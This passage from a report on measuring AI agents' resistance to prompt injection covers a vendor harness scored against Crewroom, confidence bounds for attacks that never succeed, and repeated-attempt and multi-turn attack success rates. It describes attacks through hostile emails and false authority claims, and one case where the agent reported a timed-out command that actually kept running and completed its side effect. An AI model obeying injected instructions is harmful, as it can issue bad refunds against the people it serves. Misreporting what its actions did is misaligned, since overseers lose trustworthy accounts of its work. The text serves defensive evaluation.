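The 83 rules in Joshi's catalogue are invariant clauses, meaning that they should hold on every run. Besides the 56 with passing tests in Crewroom, Joshi labels 12 as believed, often on the basis of reasoning or partial tests, and 15 as open, meaning unresolved or false in Crewroom. A shorter checklist groups the requirements into 30 items:

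| Result in Crewroom | Items |
|---|---|
| Holds | 11 |
| Does not hold | 14 |
| Not tested | 5 |

An item fails if any tested part of it fails, so the score is lower than one might expect from the 56 tested clauses. The 14 failures come from 12 separate observations, since one fault can break several items. In one observation, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

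Joshi wrote the harness, the checklist and the scoring rule, and nobody else scored the result. Most scenarios ran once, and the test programs are not public. The score therefore cannot be used to compare Crewroom with other products. The low score makes the exercise more credible, however, because an author trying to advertise a harness would be unlikely to publish a low score.

### What zero successes can show

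Suppose the shop sends its agent 29 hostile emails and none of them succeeds. If each email had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of 29 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁹. The highest success rate still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^29 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.098
```

The true rate could therefore be about 10%. At that rate, 1,000 hostile emails would produce around 100 bad refunds. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the rate. To bring the limit down to 1%, the shop would need 299 independent trials without a success.

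Trials are often not independent. Sending the same email 29 times tests only one attack. Attackers also learn from their failures. For example, the 10% limit does not apply to ScopeGate's 29 refusals of GLM-5.2, because the model could adjust each new attempt. The limit also does not cover a new attacker with a better method.

Published results show how far repeated attempts can depart from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of that older model by the security company Gray Swan. The last column shows what independent attempts would have produced:

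| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

A likely explanation is that some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others gave way quickly. The average for a single attempt would then understate the danger to the weak targets.

The attack success rate also depends on the attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models over several turns. In a scenario that relied on false claims of authority, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 26 of 60 battles with a mix of three attackers. In a later set with Claude Opus 4.6 as the only attacker, they succeeded in 47 of 60. Rates from small samples are also very uncertain. One success in 15 battles is a rate of 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 30%.

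Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. The rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but Willison points out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through, and advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage. For a shop whose agent issues refunds, it makes more sense to limit the refund size in code than to keep testing attacks.

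### How little research covers actions

Research has focused far more on how attackers influence models than on what happens when an agent acts. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers published from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. About 66% dealt mainly with the perception layer, which covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and other manipulated inputs. Only four papers (4.7%) dealt mainly with the action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defenses by 3.9 to 1.

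The classification method partly explains the gap. Hossain and colleagues assigned each paper one main type of vulnerability, so a study of hostile emails that cause bad payments could be classified under perception even if it measured the payments. One reviewer classified most of the papers, though a second reviewer agreed on 94% of a sample of 15. The review also stops at December 2025, so it omits the 2026 framework tests by Khan, Mellafe Zuvic, and Lazer and colleagues.
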